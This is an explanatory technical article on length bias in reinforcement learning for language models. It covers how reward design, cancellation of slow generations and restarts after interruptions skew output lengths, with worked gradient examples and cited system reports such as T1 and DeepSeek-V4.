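# Length bias in reinforcement learning for language models

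## How outputs are collected and scored in reinforcement learning

Length bias in reinforcement learning occurs when the training procedure systematically pushes a language model toward longer or shorter outputs for reasons other than their quality. The model may learn to stop early on problems that need long reasoning, or to pad answers that need only one sentence. The bias can come partly from how people or programs score the outputs, and partly from how the training system collects them. Short outputs finish first, so a system built for speed may use too many of them.

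A language model first learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on text it has produced itself. The model answers a prompt, some procedure gives the answer a number called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-reward answers more likely.

### The loop and the reward

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source training libraries, describes the training loop in TRL, the company's own library. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the model generates several outputs for each. A reward function scores every output. The trainer converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each output did than a reference level, and uses them to compute a gradient, the direction in which to shift each weight. It updates the weights and copies them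 to the inference engine, the software that generates the text, before starting the loop again.

A generation is one sampled output, which many papers call a rollout or trajectory. An agent is a model that can call tools, such as a code interpreter, and its generations include the tool calls. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt.

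The source of the reward matters a good deal for length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward is a prediction of what people would like, so it can carry over their preference for long answers.

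The alternative is a reward that a program can check. *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes a typical scheme. An output that breaks the required format earns 0. One that follows it earns 0.1, and a correct final answer to a maths problem adds 0.9. For a programming problem, the code has to pass 20 randomly chosen tests, with four seconds for each. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning took 500 tokens or 20,000, but length bias can still arise in how outputs reach the trainer and how the trainer weights them.

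### From rewards to an update

In one line, the policy gradient is

∇J = E[ A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is a generation, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to y, and A(y) is the advantage. Training makes y more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. E is the average over generations drawn from the policy, which a real system estimates from a batch.

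The advantage is the reward minus a baseline. Lambert explains that if the baseline doesn't depend on the particular output, subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average, because ∇ log π(y | x) averages to zero over outputs drawn from the policy. If short outputs are more likely than long ones to reach the trainer, the batch no longer follows the policy's distribution, and subtracting the baseline can change the average gradient.

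Older methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) train a second network to supply the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, gets by without one. It samples a group of generations for the same prompt and uses the group's mean reward:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose a group has four answers to one maths problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last column shows what happens if the trainer goes ahead without answer D, which took much longer than the others.

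| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage, all four | Advantage without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| B | 3,000 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| C | 5,000 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| D | 30,000 | 1 | +0.50 | – |

With all four answers, the mean reward is 0.5, and the update raises the probability of B and D equally. Without D, the mean falls to a third. The update then raises the probability of B more than before and does not reinforce D, although no one has judged the short solution to be better than the long one. If B had also been wrong, the three remaining rewards and their advantages would all be 0, and the model would have learned nothing from D, the only correct answer.

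The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (0.5 for the full group, which makes the advantages −1 and +1). Lambert notes that this gives extra weight to prompts whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and that some variants skip the division. Mistral's engineers compared normalising within the group, across a larger batch, and not at all, and saw no significant difference in test performance or in how fast outputs grew longer.

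Groups whose outputs all receive the same reward contribute nothing, so many trainers filter them out. In *ARC*, Zhang, Wo and colleagues (2026) recorded 88 steps of a production run in which the share of groups that passed the filter drifted down from 0.53 to 0.27. To fill a batch at such rates, a system has to start more groups than it needs, which is called oversampling. If more groups pass the filter than the batch can hold, the system needs a rule for choosing among them.

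### Why a few long outputs hold up everything

A language model generates its output one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *TIDE* that generating a single token requires loading all the model's weights from memory. A chip can use each load for many generations at once, but it can't start on token 5,000 of an answer before token 4,999 exists. Generation time is therefore roughly the number of tokens multiplied by a fixed time per token, and extra computing power does little to speed up any single long answer. During training on a finished output, the hardware can process all the tokens in parallel because they are already known.

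Hugging Face calculates how long a model with 32 billion parameters takes to generate 512 outputs for one training step on a single H100, a common data-centre chip. The full set takes about 14 minutes if each output is 2,000 tokens long, and about 3.7 hours if each is 32,000 tokens long.

Output lengths vary widely around the average. In *DORA*, a description of the training system at the Chinese company Meituan, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the 99th-percentile output was more than ten times as long as the median, both on a public set of maths problems and in production. Zhang and colleagues describe one production step in which outputs ran from 104 tokens to the limit of 100,000, with a median of 13,400 and a 90th percentile of 69,400. The longest 10% of outputs contained 34.1% of all tokens, while the shortest 80% contained 42.5%. A rule that excludes the longest outputs can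 therefore remove a large share of the training text even if it removes few outputs.

Distributions like these depend on the length cap, the maximum number of tokens before the system cuts a generation off. A short tail in the logged lengths may just reflect a low cap. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 1.3% of outputs reached the cap. *CTRL* (2026) reports a run in a model's "thinking" mode where the median length was 8,519 tokens and 19.1% of outputs reached the cap of about 16,000. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports a 99th percentile only 1.6 times the median on a set of competition maths problems with a cap of 8,192 tokens, and attributes the narrow spread to the cap.

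An agent's finishing time depends on more than its token count. Jacob and colleagues trained a model to write database queries over several turns with tool calls. On eight H200 chips, 99% of generations finished within 36 seconds and the slowest took 157 seconds. On four weaker L40S chips, 99% finished within 99 seconds and the slowest took 432 seconds. A slow tool or machine can make a fairly short generation finish late, so bias by finishing time overlaps with bias by length but isn't quite the same.

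If a training step has to wait for every output, the slowest one determines how long the step takes. *BatchGen* (2026) describes a typical setting with 256 generations spread over 16 chips. The last eight or fewer generations, each longer than 40,000 tokens, took up 30–80% of the generation time. Jacob and colleagues found that GPUs sat idle for up to 30% of total GPU time.

Better scheduling yields only limited speedups. Gholipour and colleagues tested a dispatcher that was given every output's length in advance, and its finishing time was within 0.2% of the ordinary dispatcher's. Knowing the lengths in advance helped more on Zhang and colleagues' workload, but reordering still gave a speedup of at most 1.22 times. Once the other outputs are done, one long answer remains. The system can either speed it up or stop it before it finishes, which changes the training data.

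### Waiting and not waiting

In synchronous training, the current policy generates the whole batch, and the trainer waits for the last output to finish before updating the weights. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with two ways of overlapping generation and training. In one-step overlap, the trainer updates the weights using the previous batch while the model generates the next. In fully asynchronous training, generation runs continuously on its own chips, and the trainer updates the weights whenever enough finished outputs have accumulated.

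The price is staleness, the number of policy updates since the model produced a token or a generation. By the time an output reaches the trainer, the policy may have moved on. Fu and colleagues limit this by controlling how many generations may start. If N is the number started so far (counting the new one), B the batch size, i the number of the current policy version and η the permitted staleness, the system submits a new request only if

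⌊(N − 1) / B⌋ ≤ i + η

With a batch of 512 and η = 1, the system may start 1,024 generations before the first update and 512 more after each update. With η = 0, it may start only the 512 that the current update needs, which makes training synchronous. Fu and colleagues warn that a few very long generations can still slow the whole system when η is small, and they recommend a generous limit.

The libraries Hugging Face surveyed use three remedies for stale data, often in combination. A library can discard outputs that are too old, limit how many wait in the queue, or reweight each output by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Reweighting corrects for the change in policy, but it can't restore outputs that never arrived. Discarding by age is more likely to remove outputs that take longer to generate, because they have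 more time to go stale.

Chips still sit idle in asynchronous training. On one of Gholipour and colleagues' workloads, the idle share of generation time rose from 17% in synchronous training to 27% when outputs could come from a model up to two updates behind, because the extra requests piled up unevenly on the machines. Developers therefore still have a reason to deal with slow outputs, even when the trainer doesn't wait for them.

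### Where length bias comes from

Length bias can enter when the system selects outputs for training, when the reward scores them, or when the loss (the quantity the update minimises) weights them.

Selection is the least familiar of these. A collection rule selects by finishing time if a generation's chance of entering training depends on how soon it finishes. Zhang and colleagues describe the simplest case, keeping whichever groups finish first, and observe that it systematically favours groups with short completion times. Their own system starts from the opposite rule, in which the trainer waits for every candidate group and then picks at random among the usable ones. Mistral's engineers explicitly required their asynchronous system to avoid length bias, because shorter outputs finish sooner. Hu and colleagues add that dropping long generations distorts the advantages of those that remain,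 as happened to answer B above.

The reward introduces bias when scores favour outputs of a certain length, for example when a reward model has learned to score long answers higher. The loss can introduce bias even when the scores are fair and the batch is complete, if its formula divides each output's contribution by its length. All three kinds of bias can occur in the same run, and some may favour longer outputs while others favour shorter ones.

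Not every change in length is a bias. Hu and colleagues argue that the longest generations contain the richest reasoning and are indispensable for training, citing earlier work on OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Mistral has more direct evidence. Its engineers shifted the final weights of one training run along the two main directions in which training had moved them, and measured reward and mean output length at each point. Between about 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, reward rose with the logarithm of length, so each doubling in length came with about the same gain in reward. This would be expected if the model was learning to use more reasoning, but the experiment can't separate the tokens that helped from those that merely accompanied them.

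Some of the added length seems unnecessary. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked prompts that the model already answered correctly every time at the start of training. Groups of answers to such prompts have zero advantage, so they provide no direct training signal, yet the answers grew longer, including on held-out problems. Most likely, the model learned to write longer answers to hard prompts and then did the same on easy ones. This growth is wasteful, but it can occur without a skewed batch or a faulty reward. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) starts from the finding that reinforcement learning improves reasoning and lengthens outputs, and cites experiments in which forcing a fixed model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy.

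A rising length curve is therefore weak evidence of bias, and a flat curve is weak evidence against it, since a system that loses its slowest outputs may be preventing growth in length that would otherwise occur.

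## Keeping the first finished generations and cancelling the rest

The simplest way to stop waiting for slow generations is to start more than the batch needs, train on those that finish first and cancel the rest. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *T1* to train a 122-billion-parameter model at Tencent to work in a Linux terminal. They noticed that the rule was removing hard tasks from training but kept it, so T1 is a good case for examining the rule's drawbacks.

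### The collection rule in T1

In T1's training, a generation is one attempt at a task, called a trial. The model runs shell commands in a cloud sandbox and reads the output, making more than 300 tool calls in the longest trials. When the model finishes or hits a limit, a program called a verifier runs the task's tests, and the results determine the reward.

For each update, the scheduler launches 560 trials, each on a different task. It admits the first 512 to finish and cancels the other 48. In one measured step, it cancelled 48 of 561 trials, or 8.6%. The counter for completed batches looked normal because the batch was full.

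Completion time varies with the type of task, its difficulty and the agent's behaviour, so the cancelled trials aren't a random sample. Yang and colleagues call the effect a mild bias against the longest trials when discussing training stability, but when discussing infrastructure they write that the cancelled trials are concentrated in the hardest families of tasks. These could both be true, since cancelling 8.6% of all trials may remove a much larger share of the hardest ones. They don't report the size of the bias.

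Shuffling the tasks doesn't help. T1's task list is in order of quality, so the trainer shuffles it for every epoch (one pass through the tasks) to keep each batch mixed. The shuffle determines which trials start together, but not which finish first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one family of hard tasks makes up 10% of launches and half of the cancellations. In an average step, 56 of its trials start and the scheduler cancels 24, leaving 32 in a batch of 512. The family loses 43% of its trials, and its share falls from 10% to 6.3%, whatever the order of the list.

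The loss is more serious because of how T1 rewards partial progress. Many of the tasks were too hard for the model to complete. If only a full solution had earned a reward, nearly all attempts at them would have scored zero. Yang and colleagues therefore used

r = P / 20

where P is the number of tests that the attempt passes. They chose an absolute count over a percentage so that hard tasks, which come with more tests, would carry more reward. Passing 10 of 20 tests earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. The median task has 4 tests and the largest about 35, so a half-finished hard task can earn more than a perfect solution to a typical one.

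The verifier runs only when a trial ends, so a cancelled trial gets no partial credit, however far it had got, and is left out of the update. Keeping only the first trials to finish therefore discards some of the trials whose rewards would have been most useful.

Yang and colleagues keep oversampling because it limits how long a step takes. A step already takes about an hour, and without cancellation its length would depend on the slowest few trials. Even with cancellation, the number of collected trajectories once stayed the same for 17 minutes. They call the effect on long tasks an open trade-off and suggest continuing unfinished trials in a later step, though they have not yet shown that this improves the final model.

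The reported timings raise some doubt about how much time the rule saves. Generation takes about 16 minutes and is meant to run in parallel with an update that takes about 41. If the two overlapped fully, slow generations could run for another 25 minutes without delaying the step. However, the reported step time is about 57 minutes, the sum of the two, so they may have overlapped much less than intended.

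The rule didn't stop T1 from improving or from working longer. Reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks it solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 held-out terminal tasks, from 49.4% to 64.0%. The average number of tool calls per training trial rose from about 10 to about 21 and then levelled off. The tasks, the time limits or the cancellations could have caused the levelling off.

The model improved much more on medium-difficulty tasks, from 58% solved to 78%, than on hard ones, from 30% to 33%. Yang and colleagues observe that the remaining failures are concentrated among tasks with hundreds of turns and timeouts, which resemble the trials that the scheduler drops. In six representative failures, the model used between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time. Too little practice on long tasks would produce this pattern, but so would the difficulty of the tasks themselves.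 Distinguishing between these explanations would require a matched run without cancellation, which they don't report.

### What a missing output does to the update

Hu and colleagues, who built DORA, criticise discarding long generations more strongly. They argue that it distorts advantages within a group and does catastrophic damage to training. Their experiments don't test this, because they compare DORA with synchronous training, one-step overlap and partial rollouts (generations that pause for an update and continue afterwards), but not with a system that oversamples and discards. T1's results are some evidence that the damage isn't catastrophic, although T1 doesn't use groups.

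The policy gradient gives a better idea of the harm to expect. Let L be the length of an output and s(L) the chance that the system keeps an output of that length. R is the reward and b the baseline. Each output contributes only when it survives, so the average update is proportional to

E[ s(L) · (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

(It's "proportional to" because the trainer still fills the batch, which scales everything up by the same factor.)

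A dropped output contributes nothing to this average. Neither does an output that stays in the batch and scores exactly b, because its advantage is zero. So dropping an output has the same effect on the average update as keeping it and giving it a reward of b. A long answer that gets dropped is treated as average, whether it was correct and should have earned 1 or kept repeating itself and should have earned 0.

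The baseline b now also changes the expected gradient, because ∇ log π doesn't generally average to zero over the outputs that are kept. Training acts as if each output's reward were s(L) · (R − b), so the choice of b affects the relative rewards of long and short outputs.

### An example with two lengths

As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a policy's outputs are short and half are long. Short outputs are correct 40% of the time and long ones 80%. The reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The system keeps every short output and a fifth of the long ones. Long outputs then make up a sixth of the batch, and the batch's mean reward is 0.467, compared with 0.6 across all the policy's outputs.

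Let the policy choose a long output with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The number z is called the logit. At z = 0 the two lengths are equally likely, and raising z makes long outputs more likely. The derivative of log π with respect to z is 1 − p for a long output and −p for a short one, so here it is +0.5 and −0.5. With full data, the average push on z is

½ × 0.8 × 0.5 − ½ × 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.10

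Training favours long outputs, as it should. With only the surviving outputs, and their own mean as the baseline, the push is

⅙ × (0.8 − 0.467) × 0.5 − ⅚ × (0.4 − 0.467) × 0.5 = +0.056

With the same outputs and no baseline, it is

⅙ × 0.8 × 0.5 − ⅚ × 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.10

| Outputs in the update | Baseline | Average push on z |
|---|---|---|
| All | Any constant | +0.10 |
| Survivors only | 0.6 (mean of all outputs) | +0.10 |
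| Survivors only | 0.467 (mean of survivors) | +0.056 |
| Survivors only | 0.3 | 0 |
| Survivors only | None | −0.10 |

Without a baseline, training makes correct outputs more likely and applies no update to wrong ones. Short outputs are reinforced more overall because the batch contains five times as many of them as long ones, even though they are correct half as often.

With the mean reward of the surviving outputs as the baseline, the push has the right sign but only a little over half its full strength. For two lengths, it always equals q(1 − q) times the difference in accuracy, where q is the share of long outputs in the batch. It shrinks towards zero as long outputs disappear, but it can't change sign. Using the mean reward of all outputs as the baseline restores the full push here, but only because the two lengths are equally common to begin with. A system that cancels its slow outputs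 also can't measure that mean directly.

T1's baseline comes from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward. The critic learns only from admitted trials, so its predictions should drift towards the mean reward of those trials for each task. The closest analogy to T1 in the table is therefore +0.056, but it is a rough one because the critic updates its prediction during each trial.

The system in the example loses 40% of all outputs, far more than T1 does. But a small overall loss can still do a lot of damage if it is concentrated in a small class of outputs, so the overall cancellation rate is a poor guide to the harm. Suppose long outputs are 10% of the total and the system cancels 85% of them. It then loses 8.5% of its outputs, about the same as T1. With the same accuracies as before and the survivors' mean as the baseline, the push towards long outputs falls from 0.036 to 0.006.

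Selection can also weaken the push away from bad long outputs. If long outputs in the original example were correct only 20% of the time, the full-data push would be −0.05, away from length. With the survivors' mean as the baseline, it would be −0.028, so the model would be slower to stop writing needlessly long outputs. Slow trials aren't always valuable. In one campaign that Yang and colleagues describe, a faulty setting made the agents lose most of their notes on what they had already done. They repeated finished work, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more trials hit their time limits.

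Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the outputs that finish first directly trains the model towards short outputs. The trainer discards the wrong outputs and teaches the model to reproduce the correct ones, with no negative examples. Out of every 100 outputs in the original example, 20 short and 8 long ones are correct and remain after selection. A model that learns to match this mix will produce long outputs 29% of the time instead of 50%. If the accuracies and the collection rule stay the same, that share falls to 14% after a second round and 6% after a third. If no generations were cancelled, it would rise to 67%, 80% and 89% over the same three rounds.

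### Losing prompts and losing answers

The example treats long and short outputs as alternative answers to one prompt. In practice an output is often long because the prompt is hard, so the effect of cancelling long outputs depends on whether the system loses the whole prompt or only some of its answers.

If cancellation removes a prompt and all its answers, the comparisons for the other prompts stay intact, but the mix of tasks changes. The model gets less practice on slow tasks, and what it learns about length from quick tasks may not apply to slow ones. If cancellation removes only a prompt's slow answers, the advantages of its other answers change, which is the distortion Hu and colleagues mean.

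T1 runs one trial per task, so cancelling a trial removes the whole task from the batch, and there are no other answers to that task whose advantages could change. Whether a task is removed still depends partly on the attempt, because a quicker attempt at the same task would have made it into the batch. Over several epochs, the training data contains too many quick attempts at each task, so the formula with s(L) still applies.

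Yang and colleagues also tried GRPO on the same tasks but abandoned it. Its held-out score was 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, while the main run, which used PPO, reached 56.2% after 10. One reason they give is that a group isn't complete until its slowest trial ends. Cancelling slow trials within a group would remove the comparison that GRPO needs.

Some systems start more prompts than they need and still sample a group of answers to each. ROLL Flash, the training system presented in *Part II* (2025), can run up to 16 extra prompts, and it stops generating once it has enough groups with differing rewards. In a test with eight prompts and eight answers to each, generation time fell from 125 to 37 seconds per step. Part of that gain came from scoring each answer as soon as it finished, and the test did not measure which prompts dropped out. For agents, ROLL Flash can also start more answers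 per group than it needs, in which case the cancelled answers belong to prompts that are still in the batch.

A system can also cancel generations because they are stale, not only because a batch is full. According to Hugging Face's survey of libraries, PRIME-RL cancels a group when it becomes too stale and ignores anything its unfinished requests return later. Groups that take longer are more likely to be cancelled this way.

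A system that drops only whole groups can still be biased against individual long answers, because a group takes as long as its slowest answer. If every answer has a 10% chance of being very long, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one. Keeping only the other 43% removes every very long answer from training, along with the ordinary answers in the same groups. This would happen even if all the prompts were equally hard.

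Cancelling inside a group loses fewer tokens but affects the comparison directly. In the two-length example, a group of eight has a 43% chance of having no long answer, compared with 0.4% if the system keeps everything. The trainer can then only compare short answers with each other, so the group doesn't push length in either direction. *RollPacker* (2025) describes a system that keeps the first answers to finish for each prompt in its short rounds, though it queues unfinished prompts for later.

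Gholipour and colleagues cancel more cautiously in TAILROLL. With groups of four, their scheduler stops a slow answer only if the other three have finished. By default, the number of answers it stops in a step must also be below 5% of the peak number running at once. The trainer then leaves the partial answer out of the loss. Waiting for the other three leaves enough answers to compute an advantage, but they may not be representative because they are the fastest in the group.

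They tested several limits on competition maths problems, with groups of eight and 40 training steps:

| Limit on cancellations per step | Training reward | Change in generation time |
|---|---|---|
| No cancellation | 0.779 | – |
| 2% | 0.830 | −18.9% |
| 5% | 0.823 | −25.0% |
| 10% | 0.758 | +9.3% |

Gholipour and colleagues suggest that the 10% limit removed long answers with useful training signal. That would fit the calculation above, but they didn't isolate the cause and ran each setting only once. Lost training signal also doesn't readily explain why the most aggressive setting was slower than no cancellation. The higher rewards at 2% and 5% could be noise, and training reward is an awkward measure here because the cancellation rule affects which answers finish.

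Few developers measure the effect on learning. In their survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) compared 80 methods for making generation more efficient. They found only 12 that reported improvements both in how efficiently generations ran and in how much generation the model needed in order to learn. The speedup from cancelling slow outputs is easy to measure in a few steps, but any loss of ability on long tasks may take a full training run to show up.

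### Weighting outputs by their chance of survival

Statisticians have a standard correction for samples in which some items are more likely to appear than others. They weight each item by the inverse of its chance of appearing. Here the trainer would multiply the contribution of each surviving output by 1/s(L), which cancels the s(L) in the biased update:

E[ s(L) · (1 / s(L)) · (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ] = E[ (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

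In the two-length example, each surviving long output counts five times, once for itself and four times for the long outputs that the system cancelled. This weighting returns the push to +0.10, and a constant baseline again doesn't change the average.

The weighting makes the update noisier. In a batch of 512, about 85 long outputs would account for half of the total weight. By a common rule of thumb, the weighted batch would be about as informative as 284 equally weighted outputs.

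The trainer also needs to know s(L), which falls very steeply under a rule like T1's. Suppose 560 trials start together and their durations are independent draws from the same distribution. A trial gets into the batch if at least 48 of the other 559 take longer. The chance of this is about 88% for a trial at the 90th percentile of duration, about 9% at the 93rd, and less than one in a thousand at the 95th. If a trial at the 95th percentile did get in, it would need a weight of several thousand, so a single lucky or unlucky result could dominate the whole update.

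The correction fails when s(L) is zero, because the weight would be infinite and the batch contains no outputs of length L to apply it to. There is therefore no evidence of how good those outputs are, and they still count as if they had scored b.

The problem is harder in real workloads because generation time depends on the task. A family of slow tasks can have almost no chance of admission even when the average chance looks adequate. Logs of admitted outputs alone can't show this. Even if the system also logs cancelled outputs, it can record only their length at cancellation, not the length they would have reached.

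A scheduler could keep s(L) above zero by exempting a random 5% of trials from cancellation. Every trial would then have at least a 5% chance of reaching the trainer, and no weight would exceed 20. But the system would have to wait for the exempt trials or train on them in a later step, when they come from an older policy. If it can handle late results, giving all slow prompts more time may work better, for instance by carrying unfinished ones into the next round as in *TailSieve* (2026).

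## Restarting interrupted generations from scratch

Yang and colleagues dropped slow trials on purpose. A training system can also lose outputs by accident, when a machine fails or the cluster reassigns its chips to a more urgent job. The obvious remedy is to send the prompt to another machine and start again. This takes extra time and also makes the answers too short on average, even though every prompt still gets one.

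The clearest account of the problem is in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The scheduler on DeepSeek's cluster may preempt, or stop, any job at any time to free chips for one with higher priority, and hardware failures stop jobs too. DeepSeek's engineers call it "mathematically incorrect" to regenerate unfinished outputs from scratch, because short outputs are more likely to finish before an interruption. They don't report how large the effect is, but a simple model gives a rough estimate.

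### How restarting shortens outputs

Suppose interruptions arrive at a constant rate r per token of an output, whatever the model is writing. An output of L tokens then finishes without interruption with probability e^(−rL). If p(L) is the policy's length distribution for a prompt, one attempt yields a finished output of length L with probability p(L) · e^(−rL). After an interruption the system draws a new output with the same odds, and it keeps drawing until one finishes. The accepted output therefore has the length distribution

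q(L) = p(L) · e^(−rL) / Z

where Z, the sum of p(L) · e^(−rL) over all lengths, is the chance that a single attempt finishes.

Suppose half of the outputs for a prompt have 2,000 tokens and half have 20,000, with one interruption per 50,000 tokens on average. A short output finishes without interruption with probability e^(−0.04) = 0.961, and a long one with probability e^(−0.4) = 0.670. Long outputs therefore make up 0.670 / (0.670 + 0.961), or about 41%, of accepted outputs.

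Interruptions at random moments favour short outputs because they mostly destroy long ones. A long output takes ten times as long to generate as a short one, so about 91% of the outputs in progress at any given moment are long. The system replaces the destroyed outputs with new ones, of which only half are long.

The table gives results for other interruption rates. Its last column shows the push towards long outputs as a percentage of the push without interruptions, calculated with the earlier rule for two lengths and the survivors' mean as the baseline.

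| Average tokens between interruptions | Long attempts that fail | Long share of accepted outputs | Push towards long outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2.0% | 49.6% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 9.5% | 47.8% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 33.0% | 41.1% | 97% |
| 20,000 | 63.2% | 28.9% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 86.5% | 14.2% | 49% |
| 5,000 | 98.2% | 2.7% | 10% |

DeepSeek's engineers warn that restarting makes the model more prone to short outputs. Restarting certainly makes the outputs that reach the trainer shorter on average, but whether the trained model also writes shorter outputs depends on the update. At one interruption per 50,000 tokens, an update with a suitable baseline keeps 97% of its push towards longer outputs, so the effect is slight. Training the model to copy the accepted outputs is riskier. If short and long outputs are equally good, the share of long ones falls to 41% after one round, 33%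 after two and 25% after three.

The first rows of the table are probably the most realistic for outputs of this size. At 50 tokens per second, one interruption per 50,000 tokens means one every 17 minutes, which would happen only on a very disrupted cluster. One interruption a day is one per 4.3 million tokens, and the long share would stay at 49.9%. However, a million-token output takes more than five and a half hours at that speed, and about 21% of attempts would fail. The bias is therefore a bigger worry for developers who train on very long outputs.

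When interruptions are rare, the mean length falls by roughly r times the variance of the lengths. In the 50,000-token example, this predicts a drop of 1,620 tokens, and the exact drop is 1,603. A prompt whose answers all have the same length shows no bias, however long they are.

That last point separates restarting from cancelling as in T1, which removed whole tasks from the batch. A system that restarts keeps every prompt until it has an answer, so the prompt mix stays intact and the answers to each prompt get shorter. If half the prompts always needed 2,000 tokens and the other half always needed 20,000, restarting would leave the shares at 50% each and merely take longer. (This assumes that the trainer waits. If it takes whatever is ready, prompts with repeated restarts will be among the last to arrive.)

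The constant interruption rate is a simplification. If interruptions instead came at regular intervals of 50,000 tokens, the share of long outputs in the example would again be 41%, but no output longer than 50,000 tokens could finish.

The inverse weighting described for cancelled outputs could in principle undo this bias too, with weights of e^(rL) rescaled within each prompt. These weights would be mild in the main example, 1.49 for a long output and 1.04 for a short one. But avoiding the bias is easier, because the weighting requires the trainer to know r, and real interruptions tend to come in bursts rather than at a constant rate.

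### Continuing from a token log

DeepSeek's generation service never redraws an output that it has begun. It works as follows:

1. Whenever the model generates a token, the service immediately appends it to a log for that request. Engineers call this a write-ahead log.
2. On preemption, the service pauses the inference engine and saves the KV cache of every unfinished request. The KV cache is the model's attention state, the intermediate results for earlier tokens that it consults when generating the next one.
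3. When the job gets its chips back, the service loads the log and the cache, and the model continues with the next token.
4. If a fatal hardware error has destroyed the cache, the service runs the model over the prompt and the logged tokens to rebuild it, and then continues.

Resuming an interrupted generation from its logged tokens removes the bias because a language model draws each token from a distribution that depends only on the tokens before it. If the weights haven't changed, the rest of the output has the same distribution as it would have had without the interruption.

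Rebuilding the cache is much faster than generating the text again, because the chip can process the logged tokens in parallel. At four bytes per token, a log of 20,000 tokens takes up only 80 kilobytes.

After a crash, rebuilding the cache may also be safer than reusing a saved one. In *Belayer*, which describes a system for recovering from failures in agent training, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 58 public reports of crashes and hangs in four inference engines. They could rule out a problem with the cached contents of individual requests in only 9 reports. A crash can leave a cache half written, and the engine then can't distinguish complete entries from incomplete ones.

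*RLBoost* (2025) describes a similar scheme for cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. Its manager receives each token as the model produces it, and passes the partial output to another machine if the provider takes back the first. In one test, the developers removed three of six generating machines during a training step. Compared with restarting the outputs, continuing them reduced the delay from the interruption by 33% when it came after 100 seconds and by 76% when it came after 200 seconds, because restarting later discards more text.

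*RLBoost* argues against restarting because it wastes work, and *Laminar* (2025) likewise describes regeneration after a machine failure as a waste of GPU time. Neither paper discusses the effect on length. An engineer concerned only with wasted work might reasonably restart outputs when failures are rare or the lost text is short. Length bias is a separate reason to keep the partial text.

### Regenerating the same output

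DeepSeek's engineers mention that the system could also avoid the bias by starting again but reproducing exactly the same output. A sampler picks tokens using pseudorandom numbers determined by a starting value called the seed. With the same seed, the model would pick the same tokens, so a long output would stay long however often it had to restart.

A restart reproduces the original output only if the inference software is deterministic and batch-invariant, meaning that the numerical results for one request don't depend on which other requests the chip is processing alongside it. Otherwise, tiny rounding differences can change a token and everything after it. The weights also have to be the same, so a restart after a policy update could produce a different output. DeepSeek has built deterministic, batch-invariant software, but its engineers still prefer the log because regeneration repeats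 all the slow token-by-token work.

Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues (2007), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over*, name three ways a system can respond to a failure. It can RESUME the job where it stopped, REPLACE it with a different job from the same distribution, or RESTART the identical job. DeepSeek's log is an example of RESUME, regenerating with the same seed is RESTART, and drawing a new output is REPLACE, the only option that changes the lengths of the jobs that finish.

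RESTART can become extremely slow. With interruptions at rate r, completing an output of L tokens requires generating (e^(rL) − 1) / r tokens on average, including the discarded ones. At one interruption per 50,000 tokens, an output of 20,000 tokens takes about 24,600 generated tokens, one of 100,000 takes about 319,000, and one of 200,000 takes about 2.7 million. Asmussen and colleagues prove that if job lengths have no upper limit, the total time always has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme delays are much more common than under an exponential distribution. A length cap limits the problem, but an asynchronous trainer might still discard late outputs as too stale, which would again select outputs by finishing time.

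### Failed agent runs

Agent runs are more likely to be interrupted because a single run may last for hours and depend on many machines. If each step fails with probability f and any failure restarts the run, a run of n steps finishes uninterrupted with probability (1 − f)^n. With f = 0.5%, about 5% of 10-step runs and 39% of 100-step runs are interrupted. The bias then favours runs with few steps, even if those steps contain many tokens.

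The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large system that restarts interrupted generations from scratch. The company Reflection trained Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, on more than 100 million generations over four weeks. If a failure stops the machines that generate text, the system retries the affected generations from the original prompt and loses their partial progress. Recovery sometimes restarts healthy machines along with the broken ones, which interrupts more generations. The report discusses the lost work but not its effect on length.

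Their failure counts suggest that the effect was small. They recorded 99 failures in the main agent training deployment, or about one every 6.8 hours. Even if each had stopped every run in progress, a one-hour run would have had only about a 14% chance of being interrupted. Most failures probably affected far fewer runs. One fault that disabled several racks of machines removed about 7% of the groups in a batch, which the engineers considered acceptable.

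Zhou and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They injected faults into agent training with a probability of 0.5%, which affected about 9% of runs and visibly changed the validation curves. This shows that rare faults can affect training, but it doesn't show that length bias caused the change. Faults can also mislead the model. In one example, an injected out-of-memory error looked like an ordinary result, and the agent looked for a memory problem instead of the actual bug.

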